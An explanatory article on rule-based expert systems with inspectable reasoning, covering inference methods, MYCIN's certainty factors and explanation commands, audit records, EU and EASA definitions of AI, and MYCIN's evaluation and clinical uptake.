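# Rule-based systems with inspectable reasoning in medicine, law and aerospace

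## How a rule-based system reaches a conclusion

A rule-based system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying written if-then rules to stated facts. Hospitals use such systems to warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, tax and benefits offices use them to work out what a person owes or is owed, and autopilots have for decades followed rules that engineers wrote in code. The systems appeal to all three fields for much the same reason, which is that a competent person can later check each step that led to a decision. All three fields now also use neural networks, which do not provide such steps.

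### Facts, rules and an engine

A *fact* is a statement that the system takes as given, such as "the patient has asthma". The *rule base* is the set of if-then rules, written so that people can read them. The *inference engine* is the program that works out which rules apply to the facts and draws the conclusions.

*Rule-Based Expert Systems and Beyond* (Kingston, 1987), a talk to a conference of accountants, gives an example of a rule its audience might have wanted: if a dealer has made more than 20 deals in a share today, and the price has moved by less than 3 pence, then conclude that the dealer is possibly breaching the Financial Services Act, and investigate the commission on each deal. Someone who has never written a program can read that rule and question its details, such as the threshold of 20 deals.

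Rule-based systems differ from ordinary programs because their rules are separate from the engine that applies them. In a language such as COBOL, as Kingston pointed out, the programmer has to specify the flow of control from one part of the program to the next. In a rule-based system, the engine selects a rule when the facts match its conditions. Companies could therefore sell the engine without rules, as a "shell", and leave the buyer to add rules about credit or sick pay.

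A very small example is enough to show the machinery. The system holds two facts:

- The patient has asthma.
- A doctor has ordered propranolol for the patient.

It also holds two rules:

- **Rule 1.** IF the ordered drug is propranolol, THEN the ordered drug is a non-selective beta-blocker.
- **Rule 2.** IF the ordered drug is a non-selective beta-blocker AND the patient has asthma, THEN raise an alert.

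Beta-blockers slow the heart by blocking receptors for adrenaline. Non-selective ones also block the receptors that help keep the airways open, so they are dangerous for people with asthma.

### From facts to conclusions

*Forward chaining* starts from the facts. The engine compares them with the conditions of every rule, applies a rule whose conditions all hold, and adds its conclusion to the facts. It repeats this until no rule produces a new conclusion.

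On the first pass Rule 2 has only one of its two conditions: the patient has asthma, but no fact yet states that the drug is a non-selective beta-blocker. Rule 1 has all it needs, so the engine applies it. That supplies the missing condition, and on the next pass Rule 2 goes through. The record of these steps is the *trace*:

| Step | Rule applied | Facts it used | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
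| 1 | Rule 1 | Propranolol is on order | The ordered drug is a non-selective beta-blocker |
| 2 | Rule 2 | The ordered drug is a non-selective beta-blocker; the patient has asthma | Alert |

The facts determined that the engine applied Rule 1 first, and listing Rule 2 above Rule 1 in the file would not have changed the result. Each line of the table shows a stated rule applied directly to stated facts. Inference that works this way is called *transparent inference*.

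In a large rule base, several rules may be ready to apply at once, and the engine needs a policy for choosing among them. It may choose the rule with the most conditions, the rule that uses the newest fact, or the rule its author gave the highest priority. The policy can affect the result, so a reader has to know both the policy and the rules to predict the system's behaviour.

### From a question to the facts it needs

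*Backward chaining* works in the opposite direction. The engine starts with a question, here whether this order calls for an alert, and looks for rules that could answer it. Only Rule 2 concludes with an alert, so the engine next checks that rule's conditions, which are that the drug is a non-selective beta-blocker and that the patient has asthma. Rule 1 establishes the first because the drug is propranolol, and the patient's record confirms the second. The engine therefore concludes that the order calls for an alert, using the same rules and facts as before.

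The two methods handle missing facts differently. Suppose nobody has recorded whether the patient has asthma. A plain forward-chaining engine never completes Rule 2 and produces no output, which on the screen looks exactly like a safe prescription. A backward-chaining engine reaches the gap while searching for that fact, so it can prompt the doctor for it. Kingston noted that many expert systems gathered their data this way, with each question tied to a rule, so that users never had to answer questions for rules irrelevant to the case. Backward chaining therefore suits consultations, where there are a few possible answers and each question takes up somebody's time. Forward chaining suits monitoring, where data arrive without being requested and the system has to infer what follows from them. Some problems suit neither method, and by 1987 the larger commercial toolkits let programmers combine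 the two.

### Rules that are only probably right

Rule 1 is always true, but most medical knowledge is less certain. A finding suggests a disease, more or less strongly. The best-known early attempt to put such knowledge into rules was MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining, and an expert assigned each rule a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true).

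A set of conditions joined by "and" is as certain as its least certain member, so conditions at 0.9 and 0.8 together count as 0.8. The engine multiplies that figure by the rule's own certainty factor. If the rule's factor is 0.75, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In EMYCIN, which is MYCIN's engine without the medical knowledge, a premise counts as true only if its certainty is above 0.2, according to *Explanation*, a University of Texas course note.

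If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, the engine combines the two:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The first rule raises belief in the conclusion to 0.6, which is 0.4 short of certainty. The second rule, with a strength of 0.5, adds half of that remaining 0.4, bringing the total to 0.8. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result, since 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The total never exceeds 1, however many rules support the conclusion.

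That 0.8 measures a change in belief, not an 80 per cent chance that the conclusion is true. Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan defined the factor this way because they had found that an expert who put the evidence for streptococcus at 0.7 would not accept that the same evidence counted 0.3 against it, as a probability would require. For favourable evidence, the factor is the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible, or (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) is the probability after it.

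J. Barclay Adams showed in 1976 that certainty factors can rank two hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one diagnosis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8, the first gets a factor of 0.5 and the second gets 0.75. The system then ranks the second higher, although the first is still more probable. Adams also showed that the rule for combining factors agrees with probability theory only under strong independence assumptions. If two rules rely on the same laboratory result, for example, the system counts that result twice.

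A decade later David Heckerman worked out a consistent interpretation of the factors. A positive factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The 0.6 then corresponds to a ratio of 2.5 and the 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Independent ratios multiply, which gives 5, and (5 − 1)/5 is 0.8, the same result as MYCIN's formula. But a factor of 0.8 can leave a disease very improbable. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, evidence of that strength raises the chance to a little under 5 per cent, whereas it would raise an even chance to 83 per cent.

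Adams thought that MYCIN worked despite these problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. That may well be right, but it doesn't justify the method in general. A reader of the trace can follow every step and see the number on each rule, but a hospital cannot check that number by counting cases because it is not a frequency.

### The contrast with a neural network

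A neural network trained on past prescriptions might raise the same alert about propranolol. It takes in the order and the patient's record as a list of numbers, multiplies these by its parameters (numbers adjusted during training), adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a score, say 0.93, which is high enough to trigger the alert. An engineer can print every parameter and, with enough patience, redo the arithmetic by hand. But no parameter can be read as a statement that propranolol is a beta-blocker or that asthma matters, and either fact may influence the score through thousands of parameters that also serve other purposes. Such a model is *opaque* in the sense that people cannot read its steps as reasons. MYCIN also used doubtful numbers, but each was attached to a written rule that a doctor could dispute.

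### From expert systems to rule engines

Work on expert systems, programs meant to match a human specialist by using the specialist's own rules, began in the mid-1960s, and Kingston dates their arrival on the market to the mid-1980s. MYCIN was developed between those dates. By 1987 the accountants Coopers & Lybrand had field-tested a system that planned audits on a portable PC, and a firm in Slough sold one that advised on statutory sick pay. The Bank of America had one that looked for errors in letters of credit, but going through its questions took longer than having a clerk do the check, so the bank used it mostly for training. Digital Equipment Corporation was more successful with XCON, which worked out the components for customers' computer orders. Commercial enthusiasm faded at the end of the decade because large rule bases were expensive to maintain, but the technique stayed in use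 under other names. Banks, insurers and hospitals still use rule engines in ordinary business software, often without calling them artificial intelligence.

### Three things that people call rule-based

Partly because of this history, the phrase "rule-based" now covers software of quite different kinds.

In a **fixed program**, people write all the rules and the order in which the machine applies them, so every path through the program is written out in the code. A programmer could write the propranolol check in a few lines: look the drug up in a list of non-selective beta-blockers, look for asthma in the record, and show the alert if both are there.

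When an **inference engine works on a knowledge base** (rules together with encoded facts about the field), people write every rule, but the engine links the rules into chains. Suppose a pharmacist adds a rule to treat any patient who regularly uses a salbutamol inhaler as having asthma. Rule 2 will now raise alerts for patients whose records never mention asthma, including some who use the inhaler for a different lung disease. Whoever wrote Rule 2 didn't foresee this, and the pharmacist may not have been thinking about beta-blockers. Kingston listed this problem among the main limitations of the technique. Rules are easy to add one by one while the system is small, but in a large system, especially a forward-chaining one, a new rule can have unexpected effects throughout the program.

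An **interpretable learned model** looks similar on paper, but a fitting procedure produces it from data. The procedure might go through 50,000 past prescriptions and produce a score that gives three points for asthma, four for a non-selective beta-blocker and one for age over 70, with an alert at seven. A nurse can add up the points, and what the model does is as easy to read as Rule 2. But no person decided that asthma is worth three points. The procedure chose three because it fitted the data, so there is no author to ask why the number is right.

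### Where regulators draw the lines

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The core of that definition is that the system "infers" from its input how to generate its output. Under the Act's *Recital 12*, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but it does cover logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. A classical expert system seems to fit both descriptions, because people wrote all of its rules and it draws inferences from them.

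The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) aim to clarify which systems count as AI under the EU's AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission counts expert systems as AI, citing early ones that encoded the knowledge of medical experts to diagnose from symptoms. It lists "chaining" among the operations that such systems use. A system need not learn after deployment to qualify, so a rule base that never changes can still be AI. The Commission excludes "basic data processing", which follows fixed human-programmed rules without machine learning or logic-based inference, such as a database query for last month's customers.

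On this basis, the propranolol check is probably AI if it is loaded as two rules into an inference engine, but probably not if it is written as a few lines of ordinary code. This is odd because the facts, rules and alert are identical in both versions, and a doctor could follow either equally well.

Other passages make it even less clear which systems count as AI. The European Commission lists search methods among the AI techniques, then excludes a chess program that searches ahead with the standard minimax method, calling it a "classical heuristic". It mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" but does not explain how these differ from the medical expert systems that it counts as AI. Its treatment of interpretable learned models is also unclear. Learning from labelled data is its first example of an AI technique, yet a passage on established methods such as linear and logistic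 regression places at least some uses of them outside the definition, and many clinical points scores come from such regressions. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm blog post on the February draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples and argued that the draft had magnified the recital's contradictions. Those contradictions remain in the July text. Most systems that count as AI still face no duties under the Act, so the unclear definition matters less in practice than it may seem to.

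The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, sorts AI by technique in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). One category, *logic- and knowledge-based* AI, covers software that solves problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, and EASA gives expert systems as the example. EASA included the category because, although most applications from industry relied on machine learning, the demands of aviation safety were leading some applicants back to knowledge-based methods. The 2023 roadmap put search and optimisation under a separate statistical heading. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a later set of slides from the agency, drops that heading and moves both methods into the logic- and knowledge-based category.

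Detailed guidance has come more slowly than the label. The concept paper that EASA published in March 2024 covered only machine learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the first proposed rules, which followed in November 2025, deal with data-driven systems. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, added symbolic AI, another name for logic- and knowledge-based AI. EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed in a September briefing for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

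According to a private summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft distinguishes a knowledge-based system from a traditional program in which people have written every rule into the code and can trace all of them. On this account, the agency wants new forms of oversight for knowledge-based systems because their reasoning engines draw their own inferences. If the summary is accurate, EASA has a better reason for its distinction than the Commission offers for a similar one. People can read the rules in both kinds of software, but the two differ in whether anyone has gone through the combinations of rules before the aircraft flies. The pharmacist's inhaler rule shows how easily the people who wrote the individual rules can overlook a combination of them.

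## What a trace shows and what it leaves out

The trace in the propranolol example had two lines, so a doctor could read all of it. MYCIN had hundreds of rules, and doctors using it usually wanted only the part of the chain relevant to their current question, so its builders added commands for selecting that part. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the commands worked and reproduces sessions with the program.

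### WHY and HOW

During a consultation, MYCIN built a record called the *history tree*. Each node represented a goal, such as identifying an organism, and showed how the program tried to reach it, by asking the doctor or by trying rules. The node also recorded whether each rule succeeded and why any failed. When a rule needed a fact that the program lacked, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN placed its node below the rule that needed it.

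In one session, a doctor uses MYCIN to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 37, listing the conditions already established separately from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

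The doctor types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. The program moves one level up the tree and prints Rule 3, which uses the category to work out the identity. With each further WHY, the program moves up another level, until it reaches the goal of the whole consultation.

The HOW command goes down the tree. The program numbers the lines of its answers, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. It replies that Rule 27 gave 0.8 support to this conclusion and 0.2 support to the conclusion that the organism grows only without oxygen. If the doctor asks HOW about the stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered. The chain ends there because the doctor's answer is the program's only source for that fact.

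MYCIN could print its rules in English because its developers built every rule from 60 standard parts, each with a sentence template. They wrote a small routine for each type of question and built in the information it needed about the engine, rather than trying to make the program read the engine's code as it read the rules. If somebody changed the engine without updating the routines, the explanations could be wrong even though the rules were still legible.

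Makers of commercial shells copied the two commands, and Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, found them still widely used, with minor variations. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, judged that most expert systems of their day gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

### Why not?

A doctor who expected a different answer will want to know why the program did not reach it. In another of the printed exchanges, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program searches for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, finds only Rule 33, and checks whether it was used. Rule 33 requires the organism to be a coccus, which is spherical. The program had already established that this condition was false, so it never tried the rule. In answer to a follow-up question, it explains that the organism was definitely a rod,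 which excluded the other shapes.

The University of Texas course note describes the simplest form of the method, which goes through the rules that match the conclusion and reports the first false condition. EMYCIN's threshold is 0.2, so a condition with weak evidence in its favour, say 0.15, is reported as having failed. The method also stops at the first failure, so it can miss later conditions that failed too, and the doctor cannot assume that changing the reported fact would have changed the result.

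Some rules go unused for other reasons. In one case, MYCIN did not use Rule 112 because that would have meant deriving the organism's identity from itself through three other rules, and it offered to print the whole circle. It never looked for one patient's blood count because the only rule that used the count belonged to a goal that never arose. But the history tree has no node for a rule that nobody wrote. If the rule base has no rule for a disease, the system could not have considered that disease, and the trace contains no failed step to show the omission.

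### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. The engine needs only the patient's age to apply the rule, and the trace takes one line. In April 1975, William Clancey, who had joined the project that January, wrote an essay asking why this rule was so difficult to understand. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

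The missing reason is that the drug settles in a child's developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule base mentioned neither bones nor teeth. Clancey learned how much this mattered while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports being completely surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. (The paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983 and is usually cited under that date.) GUIDON could display a rule but could not justify it, because MYCIN contained no justification for it.

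The rule could reasonably leave out the steps between the drug and the teeth, because they are the same for every child and the engine would gain nothing by going through them each time. Doctors leave them out too. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave a reason so slowly and tentatively that they had clearly not been using it.

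It is also not obvious how much of the reason to write down. Clancey expanded the tetracycline rule into a chain with three intermediate steps, and pointed out that anyone who kept going would soon reach the theory of chemical bonding. He thought an explanation could stop at something the listener already accepts, such as that black teeth are undesirable. Some rules need hardly any support, such as MYCIN's rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Leaving out the reason is a serious problem mainly for rules that rest on a causal process the reader may not know.

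A person who knows the reason for a rule can also tell when to ignore it. A doctor may decide to accept the stained teeth that tetracycline causes, because the infection might kill the child. Clancey's other example is a fungal meningitis, caused by *Coccidioides*, that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, freak winds carried the organism to the San Francisco Bay Area and infected people who had not been to the valley. A specialist who understood how the disease spreads could explain these cases. MYCIN had only the associations that experts had written down, and these patients did not fit them.

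### Order without a stated reason

MYCIN's rule about alcoholic patients checks that the patient is over 17 and then that the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, and it works only because it comes first. Yet the printed rule joins the two conditions with "and", which suggests that their order doesn't matter.

Elsewhere, the order of MYCIN's questions meant nothing. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it would ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A student watching the questions could not tell which sequences were deliberate.

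Southwick sorts explanations into three kinds, using the example of a car that has stalled because of a clogged fuel filter. A *trace explanation* gives the rule and the fact, which are that a spluttering engine may have a faulty filter and that this engine spluttered. A *strategic explanation* gives the plan, which was to check three engine subsystems, starting with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there. A *model-based explanation* gives the mechanism by which a clogged filter stalls the car, which is that it keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. An ordinary rule base contains what the trace explanation needs, but somebody has to add the information for the other two.

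Clancey reworked MYCIN into NEOMYCIN, which made the diagnostic strategy explicit by putting it in separate rules. If a user asked why the program had asked about a recent hospital stay, it could answer that it was rounding out the diagnosis with the patient's medical history. To build NEOMYCIN, Clancey's group had to spend many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, working out what the rules were for.

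### XPLAIN: a program written from its reasons

William Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that did not chain rules as MYCIN did. It recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. The margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one is small and varies between patients. The program looked for conditions that make a patient more sensitive to the drug and lowered the dose if it found any.

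*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes informal trials in the spring of 1979, when medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud. The program could answer their questions about how it calculated things, but they also asked why it was doing those calculations. When one asked why it called for a temporary reduction in the dose, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

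The program could translate its own code into English, reporting, for instance, that if the patient's serum calcium was above 10, it set a reduction factor of 0.75. It could not explain that high calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, that digitalis does the same, and that the two together can cause a dangerous rhythm. The programmers had known this when they chose the factor, but the code ran without that knowledge. The translations also included steps that only updated the program's internal records. For example, a doctor reading how the program had dealt with an underactive thyroid would see that it had removed "myxedema" from the "degradable conditions".

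One remedy was to attach a written explanation to each piece of code. Swartout rejected this because a programmer can change the code without updating the explanation, which then misdescribes what the program does. His own system, XPLAIN, used the reasons to create the program, starting from two bodies of written knowledge. The *domain model* held facts about the body and the drug, such as the effect of calcium on the heart. The *domain principles* held general advice on treatment, such as lowering the dose when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous.

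A program called the writer then started from an abstract goal, such as giving the drug safely, and broke it into smaller goals until it reached steps a computer could carry out. It recorded these decisions in a tree called the *refinement structure*. When a doctor asked why the dose was lower, XPLAIN found the current step in the tree and stated in English the facts and the principle that had produced it. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) reports that he rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program this way and got better explanations.

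The method keeps the justification and the code consistent because both come from the same facts, but it does not ensure that the facts are true. An error in the domain model would produce a wrong dose and a coherent explanation of why it was right. Clancey had moved towards a similar view by 1993. He had first thought of a justification as objective documentation that a rule was correct, but came to see it as a design rationale, a record of why people had chosen the rule and what was wrong with the previous one. That seems the safer way to read any justification in a rule base, including XPLAIN's.

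### Five properties that people run together

Someone who asks for a "transparent" system may want any of several things. A rule base is *readable* if a competent person can understand each rule. A decision is *traceable* if the system records the rules and facts that led to it. (In aviation, traceability means documented links from safety requirements to code and tests.) A decision is *explainable* if somebody can give the people concerned a reason they understand. It is *auditable* if an outsider can establish afterwards how it was made and whether the rules in force permitted it. It is *correct* if it is right about the patient, the claim or the aircraft.

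A system can have any one of these and lack another:

| Has | Lacks | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Traceable | A ward pins its prescribing rules to the wall, but the program that applies them keeps no log |
| Readable | Explainable | The tetracycline rule, when neither the program nor anyone on duty knows the reason for it |
| Readable | Auditable | A hospital publishes its current rules but deletes old ones, so nobody can tell what applied last March |
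| Readable | Correct | The pharmacist's rule that treats every regular user of a salbutamol inhaler as having asthma |
| Traceable | Explainable | The digitalis program's complete and baffling steps for an underactive thyroid |
| Traceable | Auditable | A MYCIN chain that ends in "You said so", with nothing to show who typed the answer or from which laboratory report |
| Traceable | Correct | Certainty factors that rank the less probable diagnosis first, with all the arithmetic on view |
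| Explainable | Auditable | A specialist gives a clear reason over the telephone and nobody writes it down |
| Correct | Explainable | A doctor follows a sound rule that she cannot justify |
| Auditable | Correct | A full record of a program applying its approved rules to one of the Bay Area meningitis patients and missing the disease |

Explanations can also differ from the trace by design. Lacave and Diez describe work by Michael Wick and colleagues on *reconstructive explanation*, which treats solving a problem and explaining the solution as separate tasks. People who explain how they solved something leave out most of the steps they took and sometimes add arguments they didn't use at the time. Wick's prototype, REX, similarly took clues from the expert system's reasoning and built a new argument around them. The result may well be easier to follow, but an auditor cannot use it to establish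 what the program did. Post-hoc explanations of neural networks have the same problem.

### When there are too many rules to read

The examples so far have involved one rule or a short chain, and it is harder to say whether a larger system is still "readable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished two things the word might mean. A person can *simulate* a model if they can work through every calculation from its inputs in a reasonable time. A model is *decomposable* if a person can understand what each of its parts means. Lipton argued that rules and decision trees don't automatically have either property, since a long enough list of rules may be harder to understand than a small neural network.

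Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON, Digital Equipment Corporation's system for computer orders, had grown to about 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Nobody could simulate 6,200 rules, and the rules were not fully decomposable either. XCON worked by forward chaining, and its engine chose among competing rules partly by how recent the facts were and how specific the conditions were. An engineer could read a rule and know what it would do if selected, but not when the engine would select it. Digital began to rewrite XCON in a language called RIME, which made more of this ordering explicit.

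A trace would still show what XCON had done with a particular order, but it would be much less useful for predicting how a new rule would affect the next order. MYCIN's developers had found the same on a smaller scale. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, notes that the HOW command gave them little help with the harder faults, which came from complex and unexpected interactions between rules.

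A decision tree with thousands of branches is easier to inspect than its size suggests. If it asks every patient 12 yes-or-no questions, it can have 2¹², or 4,096, different endings, and no doctor will read them all. But each patient follows a single path, which a nurse can check in a minute or two. Lipton allowed for this by distinguishing the size of a model from the work needed to get one answer out of it. The nurse cannot check by hand that no path lets a patient with asthma have propranolol without an alert, but a short program can, because the tree has a finite number of paths and each condition on them is explicit.

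Tables of numbers are the hardest case. One MYCIN rule contained a small table that gave a set of certainty factors for each of five ranges of spinal fluid protein. Clancey called it formidable, but when he graphed it he found a fairly simple relation that the expert could put in a sentence. The expert thought of a virus when protein was below 40, and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis when it was above 100. Some aircraft collision-avoidance systems use tables with millions of entries and many more dimensions. Each entry still amounts to an if-then rule, and the trace of a decision is a single look-up that anyone can repeat, so such a system technically meets the definition of transparent inference. But the reader learns only that the number was in the table. Experts did not choose the entries one by one, and a graph cannot show them all.

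The definition of transparent inference covers the steps of a single decision. It does not limit the number of rules or require that anyone had a reason for each one. This hardly matters for a small rule base written by experts, because a reader can read every rule and ask the experts about the strange ones. A reviewer of the table has to question whoever designed the calculation that filled it in, and test what the whole table does.

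### What an audit record must hold

To replay a decision, an auditor must be able to run the same rules on the same facts and get the same result. A program might advise against giving tetracycline to a seven-year-old with a serious infection, and the doctor might prescribe it anyway.

The record first needs everything the program took as given, including the child's age, the laboratory results and any questions that nobody answered. It should also show where each input came from, so that the chain of reasons doesn't end in "You said so". Southwick describes a system called Joe that stored the author and time of every data entry so that it could answer questions beginning with "who" and "when".

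The record must identify the exact version of the rules. Clancey gives the age limit for tetracycline as eight in his 1982 report and as seven in his 1993 recollections. The first version of the rule applies to this child and the second does not. A rule's number is not enough to identify its version. In the hospital-infection session that Scott and colleagues print, Rule 37 has four conditions. Later in the same chapter, the program reports that Rule 37 failed on its first condition, that the organism's category is not known, which is not one of the four. The chapter doesn't explain the difference, though an edit between the two sessions would account for it. The record must also identify the version of the engine, including its policy for choosing among rules, and the version of any ordinary code that affected the result. According to Preece, HOW and WHY did not cover the code that drew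 up MYCIN's lists of drugs, although Lacave and Diez say the program could explain the chosen therapy and its dose.

The trace is worth storing even though an engineer can regenerate it from the inputs and versions, because a replay that produces a different trace shows that something is missing from the record. An engineer could also replay a neural network from its stored inputs and parameters, but only the rule-based trace leads the auditor to a particular written rule that somebody can defend or withdraw.

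To do that, the auditor needs the source of each rule, which may be a clinical guideline, a section of a statute or a named expert, with a date and preferably a reason. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) applied this idea to the Dipmeter Advisor, a program that interpreted measurements from oil wells. Each rule's justification was stored so that the program's errors could be traced to the belief that might be at fault. Without a source, an auditor who doubts the age limit of eight cannot find out whether it came from a study or a typing error.

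Finally, if someone overrides the program, the record must show who did so, when, what they did and why. The program's trace ends with advice against tetracycline, but the pharmacy's records show that the child received it. Unless the doctor recorded that the infection was more dangerous than the drug, the auditor cannot tell whether the doctor deliberately overrode the advice or nobody read it.

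## Medicine: recommendations a clinician can check

MYCIN's developers built the WHY and HOW commands because they were convinced that doctors would not take advice from a program that could not explain itself. They acknowledge in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of their book on the project, that they could not prove explanations made a difference without a controlled study in a working clinic, and MYCIN never reached one. In 1980 they instead asked doctors what they wanted.

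### What doctors wanted from a computer

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 doctors. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 doctors who taught at the medical school or practised nearby. Both groups rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

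A program's ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, at 1.42. Being available at any time and place came second, at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment planning (−0.25) and never making an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) came near the bottom. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their demands had risen overall, but the order of importance had not changed.

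Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if it was impressively accurate, but the survey answers don't quite support that. A doctor can disagree that a program must *never* misdiagnose, since no colleague meets that standard either, and still care more about accuracy than about explanations. The doctors never had to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better. Nearly half had no experience with computers, so many were rating something they had only imagined. The sample was also local, and more than half of it had volunteered for a computing course. The survey does show that these doctors wanted an assistant they could question, and that they were more willing to accept programs that helped with their work than programs that took over part of it.

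### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN's advice had already done well in a blind test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A doctor who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from a written summary of each case as it stood before treatment. The treatment the patient actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

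Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (80 per prescriber) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
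| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN's winning score was only 65 per cent, partly because the judges disagreed a good deal among themselves. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and four of the judges would have done the same. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they managed this partly by prescribing more. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

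The test used only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best of the faculty specialists by just two ratings out of 80. People had also prepared the summaries, so the test did not cover collecting facts from a sick patient. It is still good evidence that several hundred written rules could match specialists at a hard but narrow task. The test did not measure whether the explanations were useful, because the judges saw only the prescriptions.

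### Why no ward used it

MYCIN never entered routine use, even though it prescribed as well as specialists and could explain its reasoning, and the survey suggested that doctors would welcome such a program. Its developers give mostly mundane reasons in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Doctors were generally satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and did not feel that they needed advice. To get it, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken half an hour or even an hour.

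The developers stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its rules badly out of date. So MYCIN met the doctors' first demand, for explanations, but not their second, for advice whenever and wherever they needed it.

The same group did better with ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Its rules followed existing written treatment protocols. Doctors had been filling in a paper form at each visit. ONCOCIN put a copy of the form on a screen, worked out a treatment plan while they entered the data, and let them change the plan. This took five to seven minutes. Doctors could leave most fields blank and fill in the others in any order, whereas with MYCIN they had to wait for each question.

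### The rules that hospitals run today

Most rule-based software in hospitals now requires even less work from the doctor, because it runs inside the electronic health record and uses facts already there. An alert appears when a doctor orders a drug that the patient is allergic to or that interacts with another drug. An *order set* lists the usual tests and treatments for a condition, such as pneumonia, for the doctor to choose from. A reminder appears when, for example, a patient with diabetes is due for a blood test. The general name for these tools is *clinical decision support*.

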